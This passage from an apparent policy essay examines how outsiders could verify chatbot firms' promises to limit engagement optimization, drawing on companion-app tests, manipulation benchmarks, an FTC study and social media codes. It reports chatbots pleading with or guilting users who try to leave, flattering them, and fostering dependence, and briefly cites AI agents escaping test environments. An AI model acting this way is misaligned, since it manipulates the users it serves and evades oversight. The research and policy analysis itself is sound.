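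This difference matters less for manipulation. People don't subscribe to a companion to be made to feel guilty about leaving, and De Freitas and colleagues found that people who stayed after a manipulative farewell weren't staying for enjoyment. The harshest tactics may present no dilemma, because a firm that uses them loses more from cancellations than it gains from extra usage. Companion firms could therefore credibly promise to stop pleading with users to stay, but they would still have good reason to resist a limit on emotional attachment.

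Assistants are also becoming more like companions. The people who mourned GPT-4o were using an assistant as a companion, and advertising lets OpenAI profit from the time users spend with ChatGPT in a way that a flat subscription doesn't. OpenAI may have different incentives with an office worker than with a user who says good night to ChatGPT, but the same model serves both.

Firms already hold some of the data needed to test these judgments. OpenAI knows how much HH raised daily return, how many subscribers cancelled in August 2025, and how many came back for GPT-4o. A firm could measure what restraint costs it while rivals carry on as before by keeping a random group of users on a restrained version of its chatbot for a year and comparing their renewals, ad revenue, computing costs and complaints with everyone else's.

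To learn what happens when all firms hold back, researchers would need phone records showing whether extra minutes with one chatbot replace time with another, or replace sleep and time with other people. The laws that take effect in Washington and Oregon in January 2027 offer another test, because they restrict manipulative tactics toward minors at every covered firm at once. If teenagers in those states use chatbots less afterward than teenagers elsewhere, and the firms' profits from them fall, the firms were better off when all of them optimized. If use falls but profits hold steady or rise, the tactics were mostly helping firms take users from one another.

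## Whether outsiders can tell that a promise is kept

A firm may break its promise if nobody can catch it, even when restraint costs it little. In the two-firm game, the threat of retaliation deters a breach only if the rival would discover it within eight quarters, or within four if both firms are less patient. How soon the rival discovers a breach depends on who holds the evidence.

| Promise | What would show a breach | Who holds the evidence |
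|---|---|---|
| No advertising | A sponsored link, or a secret payment for recommending a product | Any user for the link; the firm and the seller for the payment |
| No pleading when a user says goodbye | Test conversations in which the chatbot pleads | Anyone with enough test accounts |
| A break reminder after a set time | Long sessions without one | Anyone for a few accounts; the firm for all of them |
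| No use of time spent as a metric | Staff goals, or reports that compare versions by minutes of use | The firm |
| No training on engagement | The data behind the reward signals, and their weights | The firm |
| No launch of a manipulative version because users return to it | A/B test results and the reasons for the decision | The firm |

Firms reveal little of this evidence in their public documents. In *Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?*, Aaronson and Moreno (2026) compared the websites and technical reports of OpenAI, Google, xAI and DeepSeek. None of the four named a manager or board member accountable for responsible AI, and their technical reports gave little idea of how the firms adjust a model to protect individual users. Aaronson and Moreno also questioned the chatbots about user welfare, but acknowledged that chatbots aren't designed to give verified information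 about their own systems. If ChatGPT denied that OpenAI had trained it to prolong conversations, the denial would not be evidence.

### Why usage figures mislead

Outsiders would have trouble inferring a firm's hidden targets from how much people use its chatbot, because use also rises when the chatbot gets better and the firm can choose which figures to publish. According to *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, designers usually define attention-capturing features as those that maximize "time spent, daily visits, and/or interactions" against a person's will. A firm that stops trying to maximize one of these measures can still pursue the other two.

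Suppose a user opens a chatbot twice a day for ten minutes each time. After an update, she opens it three times a day for eight minutes each time. Her sessions are 20% shorter, but her total daily time has risen by 20%, from 20 minutes to 24. The firm could truthfully announce that sessions were getting shorter.

Engagement can also rise without anyone aiming for it, because people tend to return to chatbots they like. Suppose a firm trains ten versions of its chatbot without using any engagement data and releases the one with the best user ratings. If ratings and return rates both follow a bell curve across versions, with a correlation of 0.5 between them, the top-rated version will on average be 1.54 standard deviations above the mean in ratings and 0.77 above it in return rate. The firm would have kept a promise not to train on return rate and still released a chatbot that brings people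 back more often. Users preferred the replies of OpenAI's HH version of GPT-4o and also came back to it more. An inspector who looked only at training would therefore miss part of what makes a chatbot engaging.

### Testing companion apps

Outsiders can test features directly. In November 2025, Rauh and colleagues recorded scripted tours of five companion apps. Two researchers independently reviewed most of the recordings for suspect designs. The team found 87 designs that hid or distorted information, 100 that skewed users' choices, and 89 that fitted neither group. After discussion, the researchers still disagreed about roughly 6% of all annotations, so people can apply such standards fairly consistently.

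The designs included virtual currency rewards for opening the app each day. The tester also told each companion that the user was about to unsubscribe and delete the app.

| App | Daily reward for opening it | Reply to a user who is leaving |
|---|---|---|
| HiWaifu | No | Mildly guilt-inducing, after which the character walks away |
| Linky | Yes | Asks why the user would do that |
| Nomi | No | Begs the user to stay and says it would miss them |
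| Paradot | Yes | A picture of the character with a blank expression |
| Replika | Yes | Asks what makes the user want to cancel |

A daily reward is easy to verify, because everyone who opens the app can see it. Rauh and colleagues acknowledge that a single reply to a goodbye is much weaker evidence, since the same app might answer differently next time. Their tours were also too short to show how a companion behaves after weeks of conversation.

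De Freitas and colleagues found no manipulative farewells on Flourish, so a firm that promised to avoid them could hardly claim that doing so was impossible. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes from the same finding that such farewells must be a design choice, but training can also produce them by accident.

Rare behavior takes many conversations to find. If a companion chatbot pleads with users to stay at 2% of goodbyes, a tester needs 149 goodbyes for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If the firm gives the pleading version to only a tenth of its users, the tester also needs 29 accounts for a 95% chance that at least one receives it. Saying goodbye 149 times on each account would take more than 4,000 conversations. Software can hold them cheaply, but a firm can detect automated accounts and block them or show them a milder chatbot. Volkswagen did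 something similar with diesel cars, which ran more cleanly when their software detected an emissions test.

Test results can also depend on the age of the account. Brinsa's *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* describes an October 2026 test of ChatGPT's alerts to parents by the Center for Countering Digital Harm, an advocacy group. Researchers linked four new accounts for 13-year-olds to parent accounts in different countries and used each to ask the same 30 questions about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. The British and Irish parent accounts received a warning within 15 minutes of the first questions about suicide and self-harm. The American and Canadian ones received nothing during at least five days of checking. Testers at Common Sense Media had found that alerts came only on older accounts with weeks of sensitive history.

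Human reviewers at OpenAI decide whether to contact a parent, and outsiders couldn't tell whether the missing alerts had ever reached those reviewers. The promised feature existed, but the test couldn't establish how reliably it worked. A promised break reminder would raise the same problem if the firm decided who saw it.

Outsiders can also mistake a sales tactic for restraint. Some companion apps stop a conversation when the user reaches a message limit. Hiniker describes these limits as a way to make money from users who want to continue.

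### Benchmarks for manipulation

Researchers have also built benchmarks, standard sets of test conversations for comparing models. For DarkBench, published in 2025, Esben Kran and colleagues wrote 660 prompts intended to elicit six kinds of manipulative or harmful reply, including "user retention," in which a chatbot presents itself as the user's friend. They found manipulative patterns in about half of the conversations across 14 models, according to *AI Watchdog* (2026). The prompts invited manipulation, so this figure doesn't show how often it occurs in ordinary conversations. The models are also several generations old, which makes the result a poor guide to today's chatbots.

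Two other benchmarks address dependence more directly. INTIMA, from the AI company Hugging Face, uses 368 prompts based on what people have written about their chatbot companions. It sorts replies by whether they encourage companionship, maintain boundaries or do neither. HumaneBench, from the group Building Humane Technology, runs the same scenarios with a model's default behavior, with instructions to protect the user's well-being, and with instructions to disregard it. The comparison shows how much a model's behavior depends on standing instructions that users never see. A firm can rewrite those instructions in an afternoon without retraining the model, as OpenAI did when it tried to make GPT-4o less flattering.

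A benchmark of single questions misses behavior that develops gradually. Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-turn evaluation of anthropomorphic behaviours in large language models*, found that most of the humanlike behaviors they tracked appeared only after several exchanges. A chatbot might answer one request for advice sensibly and still encourage someone who has stopped making decisions without it to keep relying on it.

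Newer benchmarks therefore use longer conversations. In *CoMPASS* (2026), a language model plays a user who grows more attached or dependent in stages. At first the simulated user asks "What should I do?" rather than asking for options. Later she says that the chatbot guides her better than the people in her life, and asks it to confirm that relying on it is reasonable. By the end she struggles to decide anything without it and is reluctant to seek help elsewhere. In a control version, the simulated user shows none of these signs, so researchers can see whether the chatbot encourages her growing dependence or is equally warm to everyone.

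*CogManip* (2026) also uses a simulated user, which avoids manipulating real people. But a simulated user can't become lonely, lose sleep or cancel a subscription, so these tests measure how a chatbot behaves rather than how it affects people. They may also miss features that keep people coming back, such as notifications and daily rewards.

No benchmark can show why a chatbot behaves a certain way. A firm that honestly tried to remove flattery may still score poorly. Another may score well by training on the published questions, then choose whichever passing model users return to most often. Benchmarks are most useful for checking promises about behavior, such as a promise never to discourage users from seeking other help. Even then, publishing the scores may do more to alert regulators than to protect users. *AI Watchdog* notes that people who recognize a manipulative design still report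 that it influences them.

### The Federal Trade Commission's study

The FTC has asked for much of the evidence that outsiders lack. In September 2025 it voted 3–0 to send orders to Alphabet, Character.AI's developer, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It used its 6(b) power to demand information for a study without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The agency focused on children, but it also asked how the companies make money from engagement.

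The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* required each company to describe its plans for making chat sessions longer or more frequent, and any features designed or likely to have that effect. Each company also had to report its daily and monthly active users for every month since January 2022. For minutes spent per session, day and month, it had to give the median and the 75th and 95th percentiles, which show how long the heaviest users stay.

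For each major version, the FTC also required companies to supply the metrics and thresholds they used to decide whether the product met their own standards, the safety measures they rejected, and the job titles of the people who approved the release. A company official had to swear to the answers. If OpenAI answered fully, the FTC may now know how much HH raised the rate at which users returned each day and who approved it.

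The public may never find out whether a company has kept its promise. The FTC will report confidential business information only in aggregate or without names, so readers of its report might learn that some companies choose chatbot versions by session length, but not which companies do. The FTC's order also covers only the period until a company has fully complied with it, so it can't reveal a promise broken afterward.

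The results also arrive slowly. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, told MLex (2026) in June that data was coming in and that he expected to publish a report "sometime next year," which would be five to nine quarters after the orders. He said such studies usually take about five years. Even the most patient pair of firms in the two-firm game could not tolerate a delay that long. The FTC doesn't appear to have published any findings yet.

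Ferguson also said he wanted to understand the market before bringing enforcement cases. But he expected the companies' answers to help the agency judge whether their claims about their products were false. This gives companies some reason to avoid false claims even before the study is published, because they can't be sure that the FTC will ignore a contradiction between their sworn answers and their advertising.

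The seven companies did not include Anthropic or the developers of Replika and Chai. The FTC has since opened a separate investigation of Anthropic, OpenAI and other firms over risks to consumers, which it confirmed on 30 September 2026. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026) links the investigation to broader concerns about AI safety, including incidents in which AI agents escaped test environments and carried out cyberattacks.

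One of the seven companies may no longer exist when the study appears. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and will close its platform unless a buyer keeps it running, according to *An Update on Character.ai* (2026). Ferguson had told MLex that he didn't want to publish a report about an industry that had changed beyond recognition.

### Reports, lawsuits and employees

California will require annual reports from companion chatbot firms from 1 July 2027. According to Perkins Coie, firms must report how many times they referred users to crisis services in the previous year and describe how they detect and respond to suicidal thoughts. The state will publish the reports, but they do not have to cover engagement, so a firm could submit an accurate one while training its chatbot to maximize return visits. The number of referrals is also hard to interpret, since it could fall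 because fewer users were in crisis or because the firm had become worse at noticing them.

Lawsuits can reveal much more, because lawyers can demand test reports and question employees under oath during discovery, the stage before trial when each side must hand over relevant evidence. A lawsuit brought by New Mexico made internal Meta documents public this way in January 2026. Reuters reported that safety staff had objected to AI companions that could hold romantic conversations with minors.

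But discovery starts only after someone sues, and judges often let companies keep documents confidential until a party uses them in open court. A settlement can end the case before that happens. When Character.AI settled with Megan Garcia and other families, the public lost its best chance to learn from a trial how the company had chosen its designs.

Outsiders also learned about Character.AI's finances through its bankruptcy, because the company had to explain them to a court. In *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, Koebler (2026) reported that the company blamed its legal costs but also described a business that would have been unsustainable even without them. The bankruptcy could also change who is responsible for keeping Character.AI's promises. One bidder has offered $10 million for a package that includes the app, its models and its users' chats,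 according to Brinsa. Unless the court or the sale contract requires otherwise, a new owner could announce different rules.

Employees have revealed more than any other source so far. Hill and Valentino-DeVries relied on them to describe how OpenAI chose HH despite its own team's misgivings, and to disclose the Code Orange memo. The public learned of the memo about a month after it was sent, and of HH's effect on users returning daily about seven months after the launch. Both delays were short enough to sustain an agreement in the two-firm game.

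Rivals and regulators cannot count on a leak, however. An employee must notice the breach, care about it and risk her job. Companies can make another leak less likely by letting fewer people see test results. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some AI employees who report catastrophic risks, but a target for daily active users would hardly count as one. Leaks are also incomplete. Outsiders know that HH made users more likely to return each day, but not by how much.

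### What a verifiable promise would contain

A firm that wanted people to believe its promise could make the evidence available before anyone sued or leaked. Five elements would cover most of what this requires, and each has at least a partial precedent.

| Element | What the firm would commit to | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| A named metric | Not using minutes, messages or return rates to train models, choose versions or set staff goals | OpenAI disclaims time spent but keeps return rate |
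| Launch criteria on record | Writing down before each test which results will decide the launch | The FTC demanded the thresholds and the approver's job title for each version |
| Logged A/B tests | Keeping the results of every test, including abandoned ones | Meta's researchers published engagement results for eight versions |
| An auditor with access | Letting an outsider read the records and question staff | California's SB 1119 would require annual audits |
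| A fixed publication date | Releasing the auditor's findings on schedule, even if they are bad | California's annual reports on suicide prevention |

The first element should restrict how a firm uses a metric, not whether it collects it, because a chatbot company has to measure how much people use its product to buy enough computing power. The promise could forbid managers from preferring one version of the chatbot on the grounds that people spend longer with it.

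Recording the release criteria in advance prevents a firm from inventing a respectable reason for its decision afterward. Medical researchers register their trials so that they can't quietly switch to whichever outcome looks best. If OpenAI had registered its criteria for the April 2025 update, an auditor could have seen whether users' daily return was supposed to count and whether the tone team could block the release. OpenAI later committed to blocking launches over a model's behavior, but it has given outsiders no way to check whether it does.

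A log is useful only if the firm can't alter it later. When a test ends, the firm could send the auditor a hash of the results, which is a short code calculated from the results file. The hash wouldn't reveal the results, but any edit to the file would change it, so the auditor would notice if the firm later substituted different results. Numbering the tests in order would expose missing ones.

The auditor wouldn't have to examine every test. Suppose a firm runs 100 tests a quarter and breaks its promise in five of them. An auditor who examines 20 at random has a 68% chance of finding at least one breach. In the milder version of the two-firm game, a fine of about 3 would be enough to deter the firm, compared with 8 when the chance of detection is 25%. If only one test breaks the promise, however, the chance of finding it falls to 20%. The auditor should therefore always examine the tests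 behind major releases and sample the rest.

An auditor could also look for a criterion that the firm had kept off the record. Suppose that at each of four launches the firm had three candidate versions that scored equally well on its stated criteria, and each time it released the one with the highest return rate. If return rate had played no part in the decisions, the chance of this would be 1 in 81. Overall quality couldn't explain the pattern, because the rejected versions scored just as well on the firm's own criteria. Outsiders couldn't run this check, because they don't see the versions a firm rejects.

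Auditors could have access without reading private conversations, because software can search them, as it did in OpenAI's study of emotional use. Linthicum reports that the Stanford workshop's white paper called for closer partnerships between companies, which hold the data, and academic researchers, who are more independent. Such partnerships would help show how engagement affects people. But an auditor would need stronger rights than a research partner, because a company can choose which questions its partners study and can end the collaboration.

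The schedule for publishing audit findings should match how far ahead the firm plans. If managers think only about the next six months, as OpenAI's president told staff to do in December 2026, an annual report could arrive too late to influence them, so quarterly findings would be better. The auditor should also control their release, because a company preparing to sell shares would have a strong incentive to delay bad findings.

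## What became of social media's voluntary codes

Social media companies have been signing voluntary codes for a decade, and some of those codes included the public reports and outside checks that a believable promise about engagement would need. Most of the codes cover harmful content rather than time spent, so they are an imperfect guide to chatbots. But they have been through changes in company ownership, government and law that chatbot firms' promises have barely faced.

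Two of the four codes below are European. In 2025 both became part of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's main law on online platforms, which allows fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide revenue. The DSA requires the largest platforms to reduce certain risks, and regulators can use the codes as a benchmark for whether a platform has done so, though breaking a code doesn't automatically break the law.

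| Code | Main promise | Who checks | Cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU disinformation code, 2018 | Act against false content and report on it | Outside researchers; auditors since 2025 | Bad publicity; possible DSA trouble since 2025 |
| EU hate-speech code, 2016 | Review most reported posts within 24 hours and remove illegal ones | Civil society groups; auditors since 2025 | Bad publicity; possible DSA trouble since 2025 |
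| New Zealand's online safety code, 2022 | Reduce harmful content and publish yearly reports | An industry association | No fine |
| Safe Online Standards, 2026 | Accept a rating of protections for teenagers | An expert panel | A poor rating |

### The European code on disinformation

The European Commission initiated the disinformation code in 2018. Mündges and Park (2024) report in *But did they really?* that early reviewers found it vague, with no measurable goals and no independent check on what platforms claimed. A revised version in 2022 addressed many of these complaints. It had 44 commitments, divided into 128 measures, and a standard form on which the largest platforms had to report every six months. But each company still chose which commitments to sign.

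Mündges and Park organized a review of the first reports, which ran to 859 pages. Reviewers scored each response 1 (poor), 2 (adequate) or 3 (good). Google averaged 2.1, Meta and TikTok 2.0, and Microsoft 1.9. About half of these four companies' responses lacked some of the required description, and 58% lacked some of the required data. In response to a question about tools for media literacy, for example, Instagram described a campaign about its own safety features, such as managing screen time. The scores measure how well the companies reported, not whether disinformation fell.

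Twitter scored 1.0, the lowest possible average. Many sections of its report were empty, which gave outsiders some warning before it left the code in May 2023, about seven months after Elon Musk bought the company. The code imposed no penalty for leaving, but the DSA still applied. In December 2025 the Commission fined the company, by then renamed X, €120 million under that law, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data, which the code also covers.

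The companies that stayed did not improve much. *Implementing the EU Code of Practice on Disinformation* (Botan and Meyer, 2025) rated four companies on eight commitments for the first half of 2024. Of the 32 ratings, four were high, 16 partial and 12 low, with Microsoft receiving eight of the low ones. Two of the high ratings went to Google for its work with fact-checkers, but *Accountability in name only* (Botan, 2026) rated the same two commitments partial. In a survey cited in the 2026 paper, European fact-checkers said they rarely learned whether their work had led a platform to label a post or show it to fewer people.

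The biggest retreat came just before the code gained legal force. In January 2025, the companies filed new lists of the commitments they were willing to sign. From July, independent auditors would check every year whether the largest platforms were keeping theirs. Democracy Reporting International's *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation* compared the new lists with those from 2022 and found that the average service had committed to 31% fewer measures.

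| Subject of the measures | Average number signed, 2022 | Average number signed, 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working with fact-checkers | 6.6 | 2.4 | −64% |
| Political advertising | 9.5 | 4.3 | −55% |
| Helping researchers | 7.5 | 3.5 | −52% |
| Where ads appear | 6.6 | 4.1 | −38% |
| Tools for users | 10.0 | 6.7 | −33% |
| Fake accounts and other manipulation | 4.3 | 3.8 | −11% |
| Running and monitoring the code | 32.3 | 28.0 | −13% |

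The overall figure of 31% understates the retreat, because the companies kept most of the measures for administering the code. Without those, the average service dropped 44% of its measures. Google, Microsoft and TikTok reasonably argued that they didn't need rules for political ads they no longer allowed or would soon ban, but the drop is still 41% if we exclude political advertising as well.

Google withdrew its search engine and YouTube from every fact-checking measure, and Microsoft did the same with Bing and LinkedIn. YouTube and Google Search also dropped a promise to publish the main parameters of their recommendation systems, which was probably the closest the code came to addressing engagement optimization. Every platform withdrew from a commitment to fund and work with an independent body that would vet researchers seeking data. That commitment was the one most similar to giving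 an auditor access to a chatbot firm's test records.

It is hard to tell how much of this was due to the coming audits, because changes in American politics could also have led companies to cut their European promises. LinkedIn cited "auditing challenges" for some of its withdrawals and said that terms such as "media literacy" were too vague. But on 7 January 2025, two weeks before Donald Trump returned to office, Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking program in the United States. The shorter lists may be more believable than the longer ones, because the companies signed them knowing that auditors would check.

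Even the companies that remained in the code participated less than it seemed. In June 2025 Google announced that it would remove fact-check summaries from its search results. The summaries had appeared more than 120 million times every six months in the EU. Google apparently didn't tell the task force that oversees the code, according to the Transparency Centre's *Report September 2025* (2025). European fact-checkers, many of whom depend on money from platforms, complained in EFCSN's *The Moment of Truth for the Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2025) that some companies still presented themselves as signatories after abandoning commitments they had long ignored.

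The companies published their first reports under the new legal status in March 2026, according to the European Commission's *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2026). The trade magazine Compact expected auditors to first include the code in the 2025–2026 audit cycle, so it is too early to say whether the audits have improved compliance.

### The European code on hate speech

The hate-speech code was narrower and easier to test. In May 2016 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube promised to review most reports of hate speech within 24 hours and to remove illegal posts. According to Michalon (2025), in *The role of civil society organisations in co-regulating online hate speech*, the Commission checked compliance by having civil society groups report posts as ordinary users for about six weeks in most years. If a platform ignored a report, the groups tried again through a channel reserved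 for trusted organizations, and they recorded what happened each time.

At first the platforms improved quickly. They removed 28% of the reported posts in the first test, in late 2016, and 70% in the third, whose results came out in January 2018 (Wahl, *Application of Code of Conduct Countering Illegal Hate Speech Online Positive*, 2018). The European Commission's *Countering illegal hate speech online* (2022) shows the later decline.

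| Test results published in | Reports reviewed within 24 hours | Reported posts removed |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 90.4% | 71% |
| 2021 | 81% | 62.5% |
| 2022 | 64.4% | 63.6% |

All the platforms still met the 24-hour target in 2022, because it required them to meet the deadline for only a majority of reports. A platform whose rate fell from 90% to 60% had still kept its commitment. The removal rate is harder to interpret because platforms and testers sometimes disagreed about whether a post was illegal. Facebook disputed 15.5% of the posts reported to it in 2022.

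The official tests probably also made the platforms look better than they were. The companies knew roughly when the tests would happen, and one participant told Michalon that nobody in the relevant departments took sick leave or holiday during them. Civil society groups therefore ran their own tests at other times, and most platforms did worse. The Commission conceded in a document published by EUbusiness that some companies had removed less outside the official period. Results also varied widely by country. In one set of unofficial tests, platforms assessed 98% of reported posts in Estonia and Slovakia but only 2% in Romania.

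After spring 2022 the Commission ran no official test for more than three years, while it negotiated a revised code with the companies. It endorsed the revised code in January 2025, with the target still set at a majority of reports. *Something Old, Something New* suggests that this target reflects the earlier decline in performance.

The first test under the revised code ended in December 2025 and produced conflicting accounts. The European Commission's *First results published under the revised Code of Conduct* (2026) states that the platforms had kept their promise to review most reports within a day. But INACH (2026), the network of anti-hate groups that coordinated the test, put the share reviewed within a day at 20% for YouTube, 55% for X, and between 72% and 82% for Facebook, TikTok and Instagram. INACH counted a report as reviewed only if the platform responded, so it would have missed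 any that YouTube reviewed without responding. All the platforms except X also disputed a large share of the cases or classed them as errors, often because testers had used the wrong reporting channel. Even a simple promise about public posts can therefore be hard to verify.

### Codes for young people's wellbeing

Safe Online Standards, a ratings system, comes much closer to engagement limits. The Mental Health Coalition, an American nonprofit, launched it in February 2026 with support from Meta, YouTube, TikTok, Snap, Roblox, Pinterest and Discord (Cross-Kovoor, 2026, *Mental Health Coalition Launches Teen Safety Ratings for Online Platforms*). The criteria include whether a platform encourages breaks and lets users turn off endless scrolling.

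A company assesses itself and submits documents, then a panel of experts gives it one of three ratings. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the system's developers took no money from the tech industry. But Engadget's *Meta, TikTok and Snap are participating in an online safety ratings system* notes that the coalition has worked extensively with Meta before. Snap agreed to go through the process in 2026. No ratings appear to have been published yet, so it is unclear how strict the panel will be or whether a company would accept a bad result.

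The ratings could help parents compare visible features, much as game ratings do. Parents would learn less about hidden targets, because a company can leave unflattering test results out of the documents it submits.

Netsafe, New Zealand's online safety organization, led the drafting of the country's July 2022 code of practice. Meta, Google, TikTok, Twitter and Amazon's streaming service Twitch signed it, promising to reduce harms such as bullying, hate speech and child sexual exploitation, and to publish yearly reports. The code doesn't limit engagement. NZTech, the industry association that administers it, cannot fine anyone. In 2024 the government abandoned a separate plan for a regulator that would have enforced codes for online platforms.

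### Failed promises or drafts of law

On one reading, these codes show that voluntary promises fail when firms can leave without penalty. EU DisinfoLab (2026), a research group that studies disinformation, argues that the European code still has no proper way to hold platforms to their commitments and no definition of success. Platforms report how many posts they labelled or deleted, but this doesn't show whether the people spreading disinformation lost reach or money. Chatbot firms could make the same mistake by reporting how many break reminders they displayed. EU DisinfoLab also thinks the code took political effort and civil society groups' time that would have been better used to enforce the Digital Services Act.

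The codes can also be read as drafts for binding rules. Germany is the clearest example. In 2015 Facebook, Google and Twitter promised the German government that they would quickly remove illegal hate speech, and a youth protection group tested their compliance in three rounds. In the last round, in early 2017, Facebook removed 39% of the illegal posts that ordinary users reported and Twitter removed 1%. The justice minister cited these results when he proposed a law with fines of up to €50 million, and parliament passed it that June. The companies had not kept their promise, but the tests gave the government a reason to act and a workable way to measure compliance.

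In 2022, the companies and the Commission turned the EU's vague 2018 disinformation code into detailed measures, which became a benchmark under the Digital Services Act (DSA) in 2025. Some of these measures produced information that the law alone had not. Democracy Reporting International, which had signed the code, notes that only the reports under the code gave figures on how many researchers had asked the largest platforms for data and how many requests the platforms had approved.

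The second reading is persuasive that a code can have lasting effects, but it gives users little reason to believe a company's promise today. The first disinformation code took seven years to gain legal status, and companies dropped many of its measures along the way. New Zealand's code has not led to a binding law. A voluntary code is most useful as a draft when a government is already prepared to legislate, as Germany was in 2017 and several American states are now. A chatbot code could define a manipulative goodbye, or specify how to record an A/B test, before legislators have to do so themselves.

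### Which commitments lasted

X left the disinformation code in 2023 but was still in the hate-speech code in April 2026. The most likely reason is that the hate-speech code covers posts that are already illegal. The DSA requires platforms to deal with reports of illegal content whether or not they sign a code, so leaving would not have reduced X's obligations much. Most disinformation is legal, so leaving that code allowed X to do less about it.

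Meta also handled fact-checking differently by region. In its January 2025 filing, it kept nearly all of its European fact-checking measures but warned that it might reconsider. In the United States, where no comparable law applied, it replaced fact-checkers with Community Notes, corrections that users write and rate. By September 2026 it was testing these notes in 16 Latin American countries, according to EU DisinfoLab's *Disinfo Update* (2026).

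How much a measure demanded of companies also affected whether they kept it. They mostly kept the measures that required them to attend meetings and file reports, and dropped more of those that required them to pay outsiders or share data.

Precise wording helps outsiders notice when a firm stops keeping a promise, but it doesn't give the firm a reason to continue. The promise to review most reports within 24 hours has survived for ten years, partly because it is easy to measure, but the share reviewed on time fell towards the promised minimum. Google removed its fact-check summaries even though it knew exactly how often they appeared.

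Rivals' behavior affected firms more slowly than the two-firm game suggests. Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok stayed in the disinformation code after Twitter left and did not announce their own cuts for about 20 months. By then, TikTok was openly promising to keep working with fact-checkers only if similar services did the same, which put its commitment at risk if Meta withdrew.

### How far chatbots differ

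AI firms have already made a promise that resembles the early codes. In late September 2026, after a White House meeting, they signed a "morally binding" accord to police their own development, according to Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026). Twitter's experience suggests that a firm's new owner may not feel bound by such an accord.

Chatbot firms have some advantages over social media platforms. A few large companies provide most of the popular assistants, so a code would need only a handful of signatories to cover much of the market, though it might miss many small companion apps. A chatbot firm also has more control over the behavior it makes promises about. Facebook has to judge posts by millions of strangers and may honestly disagree with a tester about whether one is illegal. A companion firm chooses how to train its chatbot, so it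 has less excuse when the chatbot repeatedly begs users to stay.

Checking would be harder for chatbots, however. Someone who reports a hateful post can look the next day to see whether it is still up, but a tester can't see how a chatbot says good night to another user. Chatbots also change too quickly for a yearly six-week test. Such a test would almost certainly have missed the sycophantic GPT-4o update, which OpenAI began withdrawing within three days. The three-year gap in the official hate-speech tests would have covered several generations of chatbots.

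Chatbot firms would also have more money at stake. Google and Microsoft withdrew from their fact-checking commitments even though fact-checking was only a side expense for them. A limit on training for return rate would affect how a chatbot firm attracts and keeps customers, so the firm would be much more tempted to abandon it.

Finally, a chatbot code might lack the legal support that the two European codes eventually received. Regulators can use the DSA to challenge the design of a social media feed even if the company has made no voluntary promise about it. The November issue of EU DisinfoLab's *Disinfo Update* (2026) reported that the Commission had issued preliminary findings against TikTok's "For You" feed that month. But the September issue reported that the research group AI Forensics had found a gap between the DSA and the EU's AI Act that leaves ChatGPT's search function without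 proper oversight of its risks. Unless regulators close that gap, a firm could leave a European chatbot code almost as freely as Twitter left the disinformation code.

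## Whether rivals can be bound together

Voluntary codes apply only to the companies that sign them, and those companies can leave. In August 2026 Meta made a deal with most American states that was also meant to affect competitors who hadn't signed it. Meta agreed to limit teenagers' use of Facebook and Instagram, and to accept tighter limits and pay about $5 billion more if TikTok, YouTube and Snap come under similar rules. The deal covers social media, not chatbots, but it is the most developed recent example of a conditional commitment, a promise whose terms depend on what rivals do.

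### How the lawsuits led to a settlement

On 24 March 2026, a jury in Santa Fe ordered Meta to pay $375 million for breaking New Mexico's consumer-protection law. The next day, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and Google's YouTube had negligently designed their platforms and awarded one plaintiff almost $6 million, according to QOSHE's *Two verdicts in two days* (2026). Meta could easily afford $6 million, but TheWrap's *Meta Found Liable in New Mexico Social Media Protections Case* counted more than 1,600 suits with similar claims. If each ended in the same award, the total would be about $9.6 billion.

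The states sued Meta in 2023. According to Fortune's *Meta's $17 billion teen safety settlement* (2026), they alleged that Meta had built features such as endless scrolling, autoplay and notifications to maximize engagement among teenagers, and had hidden research linking Instagram to depression and anxiety. California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey went to trial first, in Oakland on 18 August, and sought roughly $200 billion.

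Some of the testimony is relevant to chatbot firms that offer break reminders. A data scientist who had worked on Instagram's teen well-being team said that only 0.165% of teenagers turned on an optional break reminder. His manager told him not to worry, because the team existed partly to protect the company against lawsuits, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in Platformer's *Meta settles with the states over child safety failures*.

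Meta settled on 26 August without admitting wrongdoing. In *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, Keller (2026) counts 51 attorneys general in the deal, from 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. Texas settled separately for $1 billion. New Mexico and Florida stayed out, and Florida's attorney general accused the others of settling for "peanuts."

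### What Meta agreed to

Meta must limit teenagers to two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram combined and block most features between midnight and 6 a.m. It must also mute most notifications from 8 a.m. to 3 p.m. on school days and hide like counts by default. The Alaska Department of Law says teenagers will face a mandatory pause after 15 minutes of continuous use, and again at 60 and 90 minutes. Meta has six months to make the product changes, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026). Within a year, it must also be able to tell children under 13, teenagers and adults apart with a set level of accuracy.

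Meta had refused to make one of these changes on its own. The states presented evidence that the company had estimated hiding like counts would cut its advertising revenue by 1%, and then decided against making it the default. One percent of Meta's 2025 revenue is about $2 billion. The settlement should cost much less than that, because it hides the counts only for teenagers.

The deal is a consent judgment, a settlement that a judge enters as a court order. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers signed it the day the parties filed it. If Meta breaks its terms, the states can ask her to enforce them, and they won't have to prove again that Meta's design harms children. None of social media's voluntary codes gave anyone that power.

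An independent auditor will also check Meta's compliance for five years. Meta and a committee of up to six attorneys general's offices must agree on the auditor, according to *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026). The auditor can examine raw data and internal documents, question staff, and take concerns straight to the committee. Meta must draw up a plan to correct any serious weakness the auditor finds, but it can ignore the auditor's other recommendations.

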